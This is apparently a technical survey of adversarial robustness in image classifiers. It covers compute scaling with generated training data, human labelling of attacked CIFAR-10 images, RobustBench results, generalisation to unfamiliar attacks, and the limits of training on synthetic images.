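Adding more images cannot remove most of the remaining loss. For the same network, doubling the number of images from 5 to 10 million would add about 2.4 points, while doubling it from 500 million to a billion would add only 0.9.

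### What the runs cost

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

$$\text{operations}\approx 7{,}822\,N D$$

For the 316-million-parameter network and 100 million images, this is 7,822 × 316 million × 100 million, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰.

Most of the large constant comes from the attacks and the network's design. Ten PGD steps, the TRADES loss and the final update together take about as much computing as 27 forward passes, or nine times as much as an ordinary training step. Each forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, because a convolutional network applies the same parameters at many positions in the image.

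For a given amount of computing, a defender can train a larger network or train a smaller one on more images. According to the formula, both should increase at about the same rate if the images are good. With the worst images, a simpler fit implies that most of any extra computing should go to the network. By this standard, the 267-million-parameter network that held the previous record was too large for its training run. With the same computing budget, a 79-million-parameter network could process more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Smaller networks also need less computing to run after training. Halving the recommended size would increase the computing needed for training by only about 10%, provided the smaller network is trained on about 2.2 times as many images.

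The largest run set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. It used 300 million distinct generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. By the rule for estimating compute, it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, seven times as many as the previous record, and raised robust accuracy by three points.

Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7%. This also beat the previous record, which was set by a network whose training data included the real images. Once a good generator exists, the classifier apparently gains little from seeing the real images. The result does not show that they are unnecessary, however, because the generators had learned from CIFAR-10.

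### How firm the 90% ceiling is

The most robust networks in these experiments are about 16 percentage points below the predicted ceiling of 90%, so the prediction is a long extrapolation. It has some support, because the formula predicted the loss well for two grades of image that the team had left out of the fit. The team had also left out small networks trained on very large sets, and including them hardly changed the loss floor.

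However, the ceiling depends on which equation is fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which puts no floor on the loss. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the 0.56 where the main formula levels off. The straight line used to convert loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere either, since it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss.

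The formula's use of FID is another weakness. Five of the seven grades came from the same generator with different numbers of denoising steps, so FID mostly tracked one kind of flaw. The formula would also wrongly treat exact copies of the training images, which have an FID of zero, as perfect new data.

A third formula handles poor images better. It replaces the second term with

$$\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}$$

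The constants are fitted separately, with B = 7,000, Q = 0.007, κ = 0.6 and β = 0.22. As D grows, B/D shrinks towards zero, but the part that depends on FID does not. Beyond a certain number of images, poor image quality therefore limits the network more than the number of images does. With these constants, that number is roughly 300,000 for an FID of 35.54, 30 million for 6.79 and over a billion for 1.65. These thresholds are rough because small changes to the constants move them a lot.

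By this formula, unlimited images from the best generator would give a robust accuracy of about 79% rather than 84%, and perfect images would give about 87%. Both formulas therefore predict that robust accuracy will stay well below 90% with today's generators, however many images they produce.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a run would need about 10³⁰ operations to get close to 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used in their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

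### Attacked images that no longer show their label

The team chose 90% as the target because they estimated that people would score about the same. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, did the same. The three people then labelled the originals.

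The people tested were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. Many of the changes AutoAttack made to fool the network also fooled people.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images still showed their class and 727 did not. In 39% of the invalid images, most judges chose the same wrong class as the network. In the rest, they could not clearly see any class.

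This changes the meaning of 100% robust accuracy. The benchmark scores answers against the original label, on the assumption that a change of at most 8/255 never alters an image's true label. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into one that people take for a dog, "horse" is still the only correct answer. A classifier could then get a perfect score only by disagreeing with people about that picture.

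Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose leaving invalid images out of the test. Their results, together with their estimates for people, are:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's score and the estimate for people both rise by almost six points, so the gap between them is about 17 points in both columns. Invalid images make a score of 100% unrealistic, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

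The estimate for people is also generous. It assumes they would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody tested. If some of those images had also stopped showing their class, the network's answers were counted as correct when people would consider them wrong. Removing invalid images only from the network's failures can only raise its score.

The study is small and not independent. It used only three human judges, all familiar with CIFAR-10 and all from the team that had predicted the ceiling. The set of invalid images also depends on which network the attack targeted. People scored 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling of about 90%, but the match is therefore weak support for the ceiling, especially as the alternative formula gives 87%.

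But the basic finding is plausible. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work on ImageNet in which small changes fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been robustly trained. If meaningless changes no longer fool a network, an attacker has to change something that matters to what the image shows. As networks become more robust, more of the successful attacks may therefore produce invalid images.

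The problem may also affect training. In one example, the ten-step attack used in adversarial training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network would still have been trained to label it a horse. More generated images would not correct this, since the attack can damage them in the same way. Filtering out such images during training might help, but the team did not test this.

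Salvatore and colleagues are less optimistic about how close robust networks have come to human perception. Even the most robust networks in their study confidently classified a vast range of images that people would not recognise. The two findings are compatible because the study's searches started from noise, while the benchmark tests only small changes to real photographs.

### More computing without more data

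Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion about computing a few months earlier. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs included a fixed set of one million generated images. They sorted the runs into 19 groups by the amount of computing used, took the most robust network in each group and fitted

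$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times F^{\,0.01}$$

where F is the computing used for training. Ten times as much computing multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Since the exponent is rounded to two decimals, the actual gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Electricity use, by contrast, rose almost in proportion to the computing.

The record run of Bartoldson and colleagues gained three points from seven times the computing, where the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues would give about 1.4. One likely reason is that the number of generated images also grew, instead of staying at a million. Debenedetti and colleagues found that when training included generated images, robustness improved faster with computing, the size of the network mattered more, and the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered less.

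Their formula may also reflect difficulties with training. They followed the published recipe for the 70-layer network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with a million generated images, but reached 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% and could not find the cause despite careful checks. They conclude that such recipes may be sensitive to small details, and warn that their own results have no confidence intervals.

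Classifiers with provable robustness show some of the same slowdown, and the choice of attack cannot be the reason in their case. One kind has a known Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast its scores can change with the input. As *Lipschitz Thinking* explains, if the highest score leads the second-highest by m, no change of L2 length up to m/(√2 K) can alter the label. With K = 1 and m = 0.5, this certified radius is about 0.35.

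In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), clean and certified accuracy levelled off when training continued longer on a fixed dataset. Each doubling of the dataset also helped less than the one before. Randomized smoothing was an exception, as its estimated performance kept improving well with more data.

### The leaderboard since 2024

The network with 73.71% robust accuracy is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. All top ten entries use at least one network trained with 20 million or more generated images. The best network trained with extra photographs from the web is eleventh, at 66.56%. This comparison favours generated images, because nobody on the list has trained with tens of millions of suitable real photographs and because training methods have also improved.

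The second entry is MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed as a way to improve a robust network without retraining it or adding data. It works on the network's internal values, using their mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, which it measures separately for each channel:

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le c\,\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

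Here a is the value before the change and c sets the width of the band around the mean. If μ is 2, σ is 1 and c is 0.2, every value from 1.8 to 2.2 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays as it is. Amini and colleagues argue that values close to the mean carry little information about the class, so removing small variations there should block attacks while barely reducing clean accuracy.

Inside the band, the output does not change with the input, so its gradient is zero, as with thermometer encoding. The attack that broke thermometer encoding, which computes the gradient from a smooth approximation, also works here. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 list give the results of such attacks:

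| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, record network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the measured accuracy fell below that of the original network, so MeanSparse's apparent gains are not evidence against the predicted slowdown.

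The leaderboard may no longer be current. When Bunzel examined it in 2026, the newest of its 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks dated from 2024. It does not list the vision transformers that Wu, Song and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The largest of these reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wu, Song and colleagues report a 3.9-point improvement on CIFAR-10 over the 71.07% network from 2023, but the improvement over the 73.71% network is only 1.26 points.

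They trained with TRADES and the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had made. Larger networks and longer training both helped:

| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

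At 50,000 images per pass, the longest run processed about 500 million images, as many as the 73.71% network did. But it used 50 million distinct generated images instead of 300 million, so it trained on each one about eight times. The comparison isn't clean, because the transformer has a different design and probably needed somewhat more computing per image. Still, it suggests that 50 million distinct images are enough for a result at this level, and that a larger collection is not the only way to improve.

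Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images, training the smaller transformer for 1,000 passes and testing it with a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only original images, 71.29% with half generated images, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with only generated images. Leaving out the originals made very little difference, as with the WideResNet.

### Has the predicted slowdown held?

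On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack and related tests rose by about 22 points between the networks of 2017 and 2020, from 44.04% to 65.87%, but it took until 2025 to gain another nine points. The latest improvement was small and came from a very long training run with a different type of network, which fits the prediction that progress would continue but require more computation.

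This is not a strong test, because few groups have published runs on this scale and the lack of new records may reflect a lack of attempts. The formula also describes only WideResNets, and a better design could raise the ceiling. The best result, 74.97%, is still about 15 points below the predicted ceiling and also below the 79% limit for current generators, so it cannot show whether either limit is real.

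ImageNet results have risen much faster. Before MeanSparse, the best network on the leaderboard's ImageNet list had 59.56% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a collection of more than a billion web images. To keep the computation manageable, training began with a long, light stage and ended with a short, intensive one.

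A year later, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% by using more synthetic data and a larger network. They also changed the training procedure to reduce oscillations in the loss, which they found could lead to overfitting. Because all three changes contributed, the result does not show how much the synthetic images added. But it matches what a billion web images had achieved, on a dataset where generated images had added less than a percentage point in 2021.

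## Whether the benchmark gains overstate real protection

The gains so far are in scores on fixed test sets, mostly against the kind of attack used in training. Real attackers choose their own images and how to change them, so higher scores may overstate the real protection.

### Generated images that resemble the test images

A very large generated training set could contain images so similar to the test images that training on them is effectively training on the test set. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, call this an "Implicit Information Advantage". They compared images by their features rather than pixel by pixel, and found that synthetic training sets were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images were. The test images that benefited most from synthetic data also had the highest similarity scores. Training on only a small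 fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

The generator never saw the test set, so it could have copied a test image only if nearly the same picture was in the training set. This is a real possibility for CIFAR-10, which contains many duplicates. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) is about removing them. Diffusion models and GANs do copy training images. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) drew 100,000 images from each of 13 CIFAR-10 generators and found that most had reproduced some training images exactly. They found no conclusive evidence of this on ImageNet.

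Generated images that copy training images can't explain much of the gain, even when the copied images are near-duplicates of test images. A network trained only on the original images has already trained on those near-duplicates, and a copy is no closer to the test image than the training image it came from. In the standard runs of Gowal and colleagues, adding generated images even reduced how often the network trained on each original.

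The higher similarity may simply come from the number of images. A test photograph's closest match among 50 million images will usually be closer than its closest match among 50,000, even if both sets come from the same source. When Gowal and colleagues compared sets of equal size, DDPM images covered slightly less of the test set than real training images did. Test images with close matches benefit most, which is also unsurprising, since a network normally learns more about a kind of picture when it sees more examples of it.

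The result with 1% of the images is more striking, but Pan and colleagues used the test set to choose them, which researchers do not do for ordinary leaderboard entries. One percent can also be a lot of images, such as 500,000 from a set of 50 million. With that many, Wang and colleagues came within two points of the robust accuracy they got from the full set.

The chosen images may also be better in general. Sehwag and colleagues used a discriminator to sort six million DDPM images by how synthetic they looked, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the original images. Robust accuracy was up to four points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic, even though the discriminator did not match images to particular test images.

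Testing on new photographs would help show whether the scores depend on the generated images' resemblance to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in particular. If they do, the scores of networks trained on generated images should fall more than those of other networks. If they don't fall more, the resemblance only shows that the generator covers this kind of picture well.

Researchers have collected such a set, called CIFAR-10.1, whose images differ somewhat from the originals. Ilyas and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that, for many ordinary networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 linearly predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended this finding to attacked images. They tested 706 robust networks, evaluating the CIFAR-10 networks among them on CIFAR-10.1, three other collections with the same classes, and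 15 types of corruption, such as fog and noise. For most of these changes, robust accuracy on the original images also linearly predicted robust accuracy on the changed ones. Croce and colleagues had earlier seen this pattern in 39 networks, but Li and colleagues consider that sample too narrow for reliable predictions.

The table shows some of their results at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives equal weight to the other photographs and the corrupted images:

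| Network | Extra training images | CIFAR-10 | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, TRADES | None | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| 28 layers | Web | 59.8% | 36.7% |
| 70 layers | Web | 66.0% | 42.5% |
| 70 layers | Generated, DDPM | 66.2% | 42.7% |
| 28 layers | Generated, EDM | 67.3% | 42.3% |
| 70 layers | Generated, EDM | 70.7% | 44.4% |

The 70-layer networks trained with web images and with DDPM images score almost the same as each other, both on CIFAR-10 and on the other images. If generated images had inflated the CIFAR-10 score, the DDPM network should have scored lower than the web-image network on the other images. The 28-layer network trained with EDM images scored 14.7 points higher than the TRADES network on CIFAR-10 and 10.7 points higher on the other images, so about 73% of its gain carried over. The 28-layer network trained with web images kept a similar share, 71%.

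The most recent gains carry over less well to other test sets. The 70-layer network trained with EDM images beats the one trained with DDPM images by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10, but by an average of only 1.7 on other test sets, which include corrupted images and new photographs. EDM images could fit the CIFAR-10 test set too closely, as Pan and colleagues suspect, or the corrupted images could be lowering the average. Comparing the two networks on CIFAR-10.1 alone would be a better test. For now, similarity to the test set seems unlikely to explain most of the overall improvement, but it may explain part of the most recent gains.

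Pan and Yao, who also worked on the similarity study, cite this concern among their reasons for excluding synthetic data from their benchmark.

### Lost accuracy on clean images

Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In VanillaBench, published in July 2026, Bunzel measured this loss on all four main RobustBench lists. The table compares robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, where a figure was available, and with the best ordinary classifier of any design:

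| Dataset and budget | Loss against the same design | Loss against the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches, where the ordinary network has a similar but not identical design. Including these raises the CIFAR-100 loss to 17.5 points, which looks too high. The loss stated for the top CIFAR-100 network implies that its ordinary counterpart is 95.34% accurate. That is exactly the figure used for the same design on CIFAR-10, and it is almost as high as the best CIFAR-100 result of any kind.

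The average clean accuracy of new robust CIFAR-10 networks rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023 and then dropped to 91.42% in 2024. Generated data became common over this period, but so did larger networks and longer training, and Bunzel does not separate the networks by training data. Results for a single design are more informative. For the 70-layer CIFAR-10 network, Bunzel uses an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, taken from a similar network:

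| Extra images in adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 10.1 points | 57.14% |
| 500,000 from the web | 91.10% | 4.2 points | 65.87% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 88.74% | 6.6 points | 66.10% |
| 50 million from EDM | 93.25% | 2.1 points | 70.69% |

Generated data has removed most of the measured loss for this design. The remaining loss of 2.1 points is probably an underestimate, because the ordinary network was trained without extra images or recent methods.

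Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose all mistakes are equally harmful and the ordinary network fails on every attacked image. Then the 70-layer network trained without extra images is better only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks, and the network trained with EDM images is better only if more than about 3% are. In many real systems, attacks probably make up less than 3% of inputs, although a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

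### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Training a network against small changes to pixel values does not cover other changes an attacker can make, such as shifting parts of an image sideways by tiny distances or altering its colours in a coordinated way. Both can change pixel values by large amounts while leaving the picture recognisable to a person.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran the test of 16 CIFAR-10 networks that Talluri cites. Three of its nine attack types limit the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm of the change. The others shift pixels, recolour the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form or limit how different the image looks to another neural network. Because some attacks are much harder to resist than others, Dai and colleagues compared each network with a ResNet-18 trained against that exact attack:

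$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the tested network}}{\text{accuracy of the specialised ResNet-18}}$$

If the tested network classifies 30% of attacked images correctly and the specialised network classifies 60% correctly, the score is 50. The best network averaged 67.76 across all the attacks, but no network scored above 3.30 against the attack it resisted least well. Attacks that shift pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

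Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against attacks limited by visual difference, with and without a million images generated by a DDPM. The generated images clearly raised clean accuracy and the average score, which reached 69.14, but left the worst-case score about the same. The 69.14 is higher than any score on the leaderboard, but the two are not directly comparable because this experiment used weaker versions of some attacks.

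Li and colleagues tested networks trained at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 against six attacks they had not met in training. One used a larger L-infinity budget of 12/255 and another an L2 budget of 0.5. The other four shifted pixels, changed colours or, in two cases, limited the visual difference:

| Network | Extra training images | Attack used in training | Average of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
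| 34 layers, TRADES | None | 52.6% | 26.5% |
| 34 layers, hypersphere embedding | None | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| 70 layers | Web | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| 70 layers | Generated, DDPM | 66.2% | 33.6% |
| 28 layers | Generated, EDM | 67.3% | 35.2% |
| 70 layers | Generated, EDM | 70.7% | 35.8% |

The networks trained on generated images also do better than the TRADES network against the unfamiliar attacks, but the improvement is smaller. With EDM images, the 28-layer network gained 14.7 points against the attack used in training and 8.7 against the unfamiliar ones. Going from 28 to 70 layers added another 3.4 points against the training attack but only 0.6 against the unfamiliar ones. This limits the value of the largest training runs, because using a bigger network is one of the main ways to benefit from more generated images.

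The average also hides large differences between attacks. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, robustness at 8/255 was a good predictor of robustness to the larger budget, the L2 attack and the colour changes. It was almost unrelated to robustness against shifted pixels or against one of the attacks that limit visual difference. The gains from generated data therefore probably come mostly from attacks that resemble the one used in training. They may not extend even to all of those, since Huang and colleagues found that generated images made one ImageNet network slightly less robust to L2 attacks.

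The training method can matter more than the data. A network trained with hypersphere embedding, which gives its internal features a fixed length, reached 46.2% accuracy against the unfamiliar attacks without any extra images, over ten points more than the best network in the table trained on generated images. However, attacks designed for this network might lower the figure.

Li and colleagues extended their straight lines to a network with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and predicted that it would reach only about 52% against the unfamiliar attacks and about 66% against the familiar attack on the other images. The prediction goes far beyond any existing network and assumes that methods don't change, but it suggests that raising the benchmark score will not be enough to protect networks under these other conditions.

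### Robust classifiers and human judgement

The usual definition of robustness covers only images within a small distance of a real photograph. Farther away, a robust classifier may still give labels that no person would. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tested for such labels in four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers.

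They made pictures on which two classifiers disagreed. For each picture they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched the inputs of a GAN for an image x that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Here f₁(A | x) is the probability the first classifier gives class A, and f₂(B | x) is the probability the second gives class B. The result is low only if the first classifier is confident in A and the second is confident in B. The search needed only the classifiers' probabilities, not their gradients. It tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, so an outsider could run it with about 11,000 queries.

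Sixty people then judged 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence for each picture. A person's choice matched the majority of the other nine about 86% of the time, but it matched the classifiers that the search had targeted only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for pictures that all ten people put in the same class.

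The average over all four classifiers had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The individual results are more informative, and no classifier did clearly better than the others. A classifier that shared people's category boundaries would have matched their choices about as often as other people did.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by testing 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often.

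Adversarial training may still bring classifiers closer to human vision. The study included no ordinary networks, and earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found that when a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues found that many attacks that fooled their best network also fooled people. A classifier can agree with people on images close to real photographs and still disagree with them on other images.

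An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can exploit that difference. If people consistently see a picture as a lion but a robust classifier confidently labels it a race car, the evasion has succeeded, even though it doesn't contradict any robustness claim for a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 4/255.

### Which objections concern synthetic data

Only the resemblance between training and test images is an objection specific to synthetic data, and a very large set of real photographs would raise some of the same doubts. Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on clean images, though generated images have reduced this loss. It also protects poorly against unfamiliar attacks. Generated images help somewhat on average, but they have not fixed the worst case.

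The differences from human judgement likewise concern adversarial training as a whole. The study did not compare networks trained with and without generated data, so it does not show whether such data makes the differences larger or smaller. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench used no additional training data.

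## Synthetic and broader data in ordinary training, without adversarial training

Gowal and colleagues used generated images to make classifiers more robust, but their training program attacked every image before the network learned from it. These attacks take most of the computing time, so defenders would save much of that time if training on a large and varied dataset were enough to make a classifier hard to evade. In an early experiment, ordinary training on the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues collected gave no robustness. Newer networks have learned from hundreds or thousands of times as many images.

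### Generated images in place of real ones

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested four networks that had learned from images made by text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. They compared these with nine networks trained on real images, using white-box attacks on ImageNet photographs. The budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. The table pairs each network with a similar one trained on real images. CLIP learns by matching images with captions, while MoCo v3 and SynCLR learn from images without class labels:

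| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12% | 16.71% | 20.9% |
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.89% | 1.27% | 3.0% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78% | 20.45% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 50.96% | 5.06% | 9.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.66% | 9.11% | 11.9% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.46% | 6.18% | 7.7% |
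| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27% | 6.31% | 9.2% |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.11% | 2.02% | 3.7% |

The network trained on generated images did worse under attack in every pair. The gap was smallest for SynCLR, but its final layer was trained on real ImageNet photographs. Some of the other gaps may come more from a poor fit to real photographs than from a special weakness to attack. A network that misclassifies half of all clean photographs probably has many of the rest close to its decision boundary.

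The attack may also have been too weak, so some of the true accuracies may be lower. MAE, another network trained on real images, had 1.34% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 0.67% under the one-step fast gradient sign method. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating a many-step one as a warning sign.

Another test allows a fairer comparison, because its three CLIP networks had the same design and were each trained on 371 million images. After a one-step attack, the network trained on real images kept 12% of its correct answers, and the one trained on generated images kept 4%. The network trained on a random mixture of the two also kept 12%, and it matched the real-image network in clean accuracy. Mixing in real images therefore restored the lost resistance, but the generated images added none. A network trained on 64 million generated images had kept 5%, so using more of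 them did not help.

Singh and colleagues also compared image-generator prompts that contained only a class name, a class name with a caption, or a class name in a stock phrase such as "high-quality photo of". With 16 million images, clean accuracy was 51%, 60% and 55% respectively. After the one-step attack, the networks kept 17%, 17% and 18% of their correct answers, so the paper's conclusion that the choice of prompt is crucial for robustness hardly applies to attacks.

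### More photographs, or better ones

Training on real images from the web has not solved the problem either. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's weakness against attacks to the lack of adversarial examples in its training. CLIP also learned from its broad data to respond to text inside images, so attackers can fool it in a new way, by writing a wrong label on a picture. On two test sets of such pictures, CLIP's average accuracy was about 35 points lower than that of standard classifiers.

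Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general trend in 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They changed ImageNet pictures in six ways:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- coloured circles, diamonds or other shapes laid over the picture
- more elaborate patterns of nested polygons
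- the main object cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- corruptions such as blur, noise and fog
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object

They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it followed

$$\text{success rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

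The predicted rate falls by about three percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, from 36% to 23% over the whole range.

However, the networks with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. At a fixed network size, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by about two points. The two factors are hard to separate because researchers rarely train very large networks on tiny datasets or small networks on huge ones.

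The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Networks trained on about 155 times as many web images came close. DINOv2 also differs in its training method, so image selection may not explain its whole lead.

Four CLIP networks, which Zimmerli and colleagues describe as having the same architecture, give a closer comparison:

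| Training images | Average success rate | Heaviest circle pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million, chosen by their text descriptions | 27.1% | 83.0% |
| 2.5 billion, chosen the same way | 24.3% | 77.3% |
| 2 billion, filtered for quality | 24.0% | 87.7% |
| 2 billion, from two web collections | 18.5% | 69.8% |

Six times as much data of the same kind helped by less than three points. The quality filter did slightly better on average but left the network weak against heavy masks, perhaps because the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

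Each of these tests applies a change chosen in advance, without using the network's gradient or even its answers. The changes can be much larger than 8/255, but the results provide little evidence about white-box robustness. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, a smaller DINOv2 network lost 78% of its correct answers to PGD at a budget of just 1/255. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work.

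Ready-made attacks can also serve as training data. In one experiment, a ResNet50 was trained further on ImageNet with polygon masks added to half the images. On a simpler ten-class test with a heavier mask than any used in training, the original network had 26% accuracy and the retrained one had 87%. The resistance carried over to other mask shapes and rotations but not to colour schemes missing from the training data, so an attacker who knew this would only have to change the colours.

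### Why generated images can mislead a classifier

Generated images contain traces of the process that made them. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* that a label names the object in a picture but does not show the network which pixels belong to it. If a trace or a background often appears with one class, the network can learn to use it to identify that class. Such a cue resembles the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

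Their remedy uses a mask M that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The program that makes the image can supply this mask at no extra cost. With f_y for the score of the correct class, the training loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The second term penalises the network if changing a background pixel would change its score. This should also make the network harder to attack through the background, but it does not protect the object's own pixels.

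A network trained only on generated images gets no feedback about real ones, even if every label is right. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) ask when good results on generated images guarantee good results on real ones. They consider two classes and assume that the same rule assigns labels to both kinds of image. The guarantee holds if the generator covers every kind of real image and none is too rare in its output. The error on real images then falls with the amount of training data much as it would with real data.

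If a generator cannot produce some real images, a flexible enough network can classify generated images almost perfectly and still misclassify almost all of those real ones. More generated images cannot rule this out. The failure is possible even if every real image is very close to a generated one, because the network's output can change in the small gap between them.

Odunlami and colleagues built a classifier that labels nearly all generated images correctly but gets almost all real ones wrong. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had another model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four recent image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts. A network could tell the real pictures from the generated ones almost perfectly, although many of the generated ones look like photographs. The researchers then trained classifiers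 on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, so a developer who tested only on generated images would have missed the failure.

Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce this network, since it was deliberately trained to learn the reversed labels. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks of different designs on correctly labelled generated images alone. Networks with lower error on generated images generally had lower error on real ones too, and for one generator, error on generated images explained 92% of the variation in error on real images. The researchers cannot yet explain why ordinary training gives so much better results than the worst case.

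The guarantee returns if neither the network's score f nor the true log-odds f* can change too quickly. Let L_f and L* be their maximum rates of change. Around a correctly classified generated image x, the network is then also right within a distance of

$$r(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right)$$

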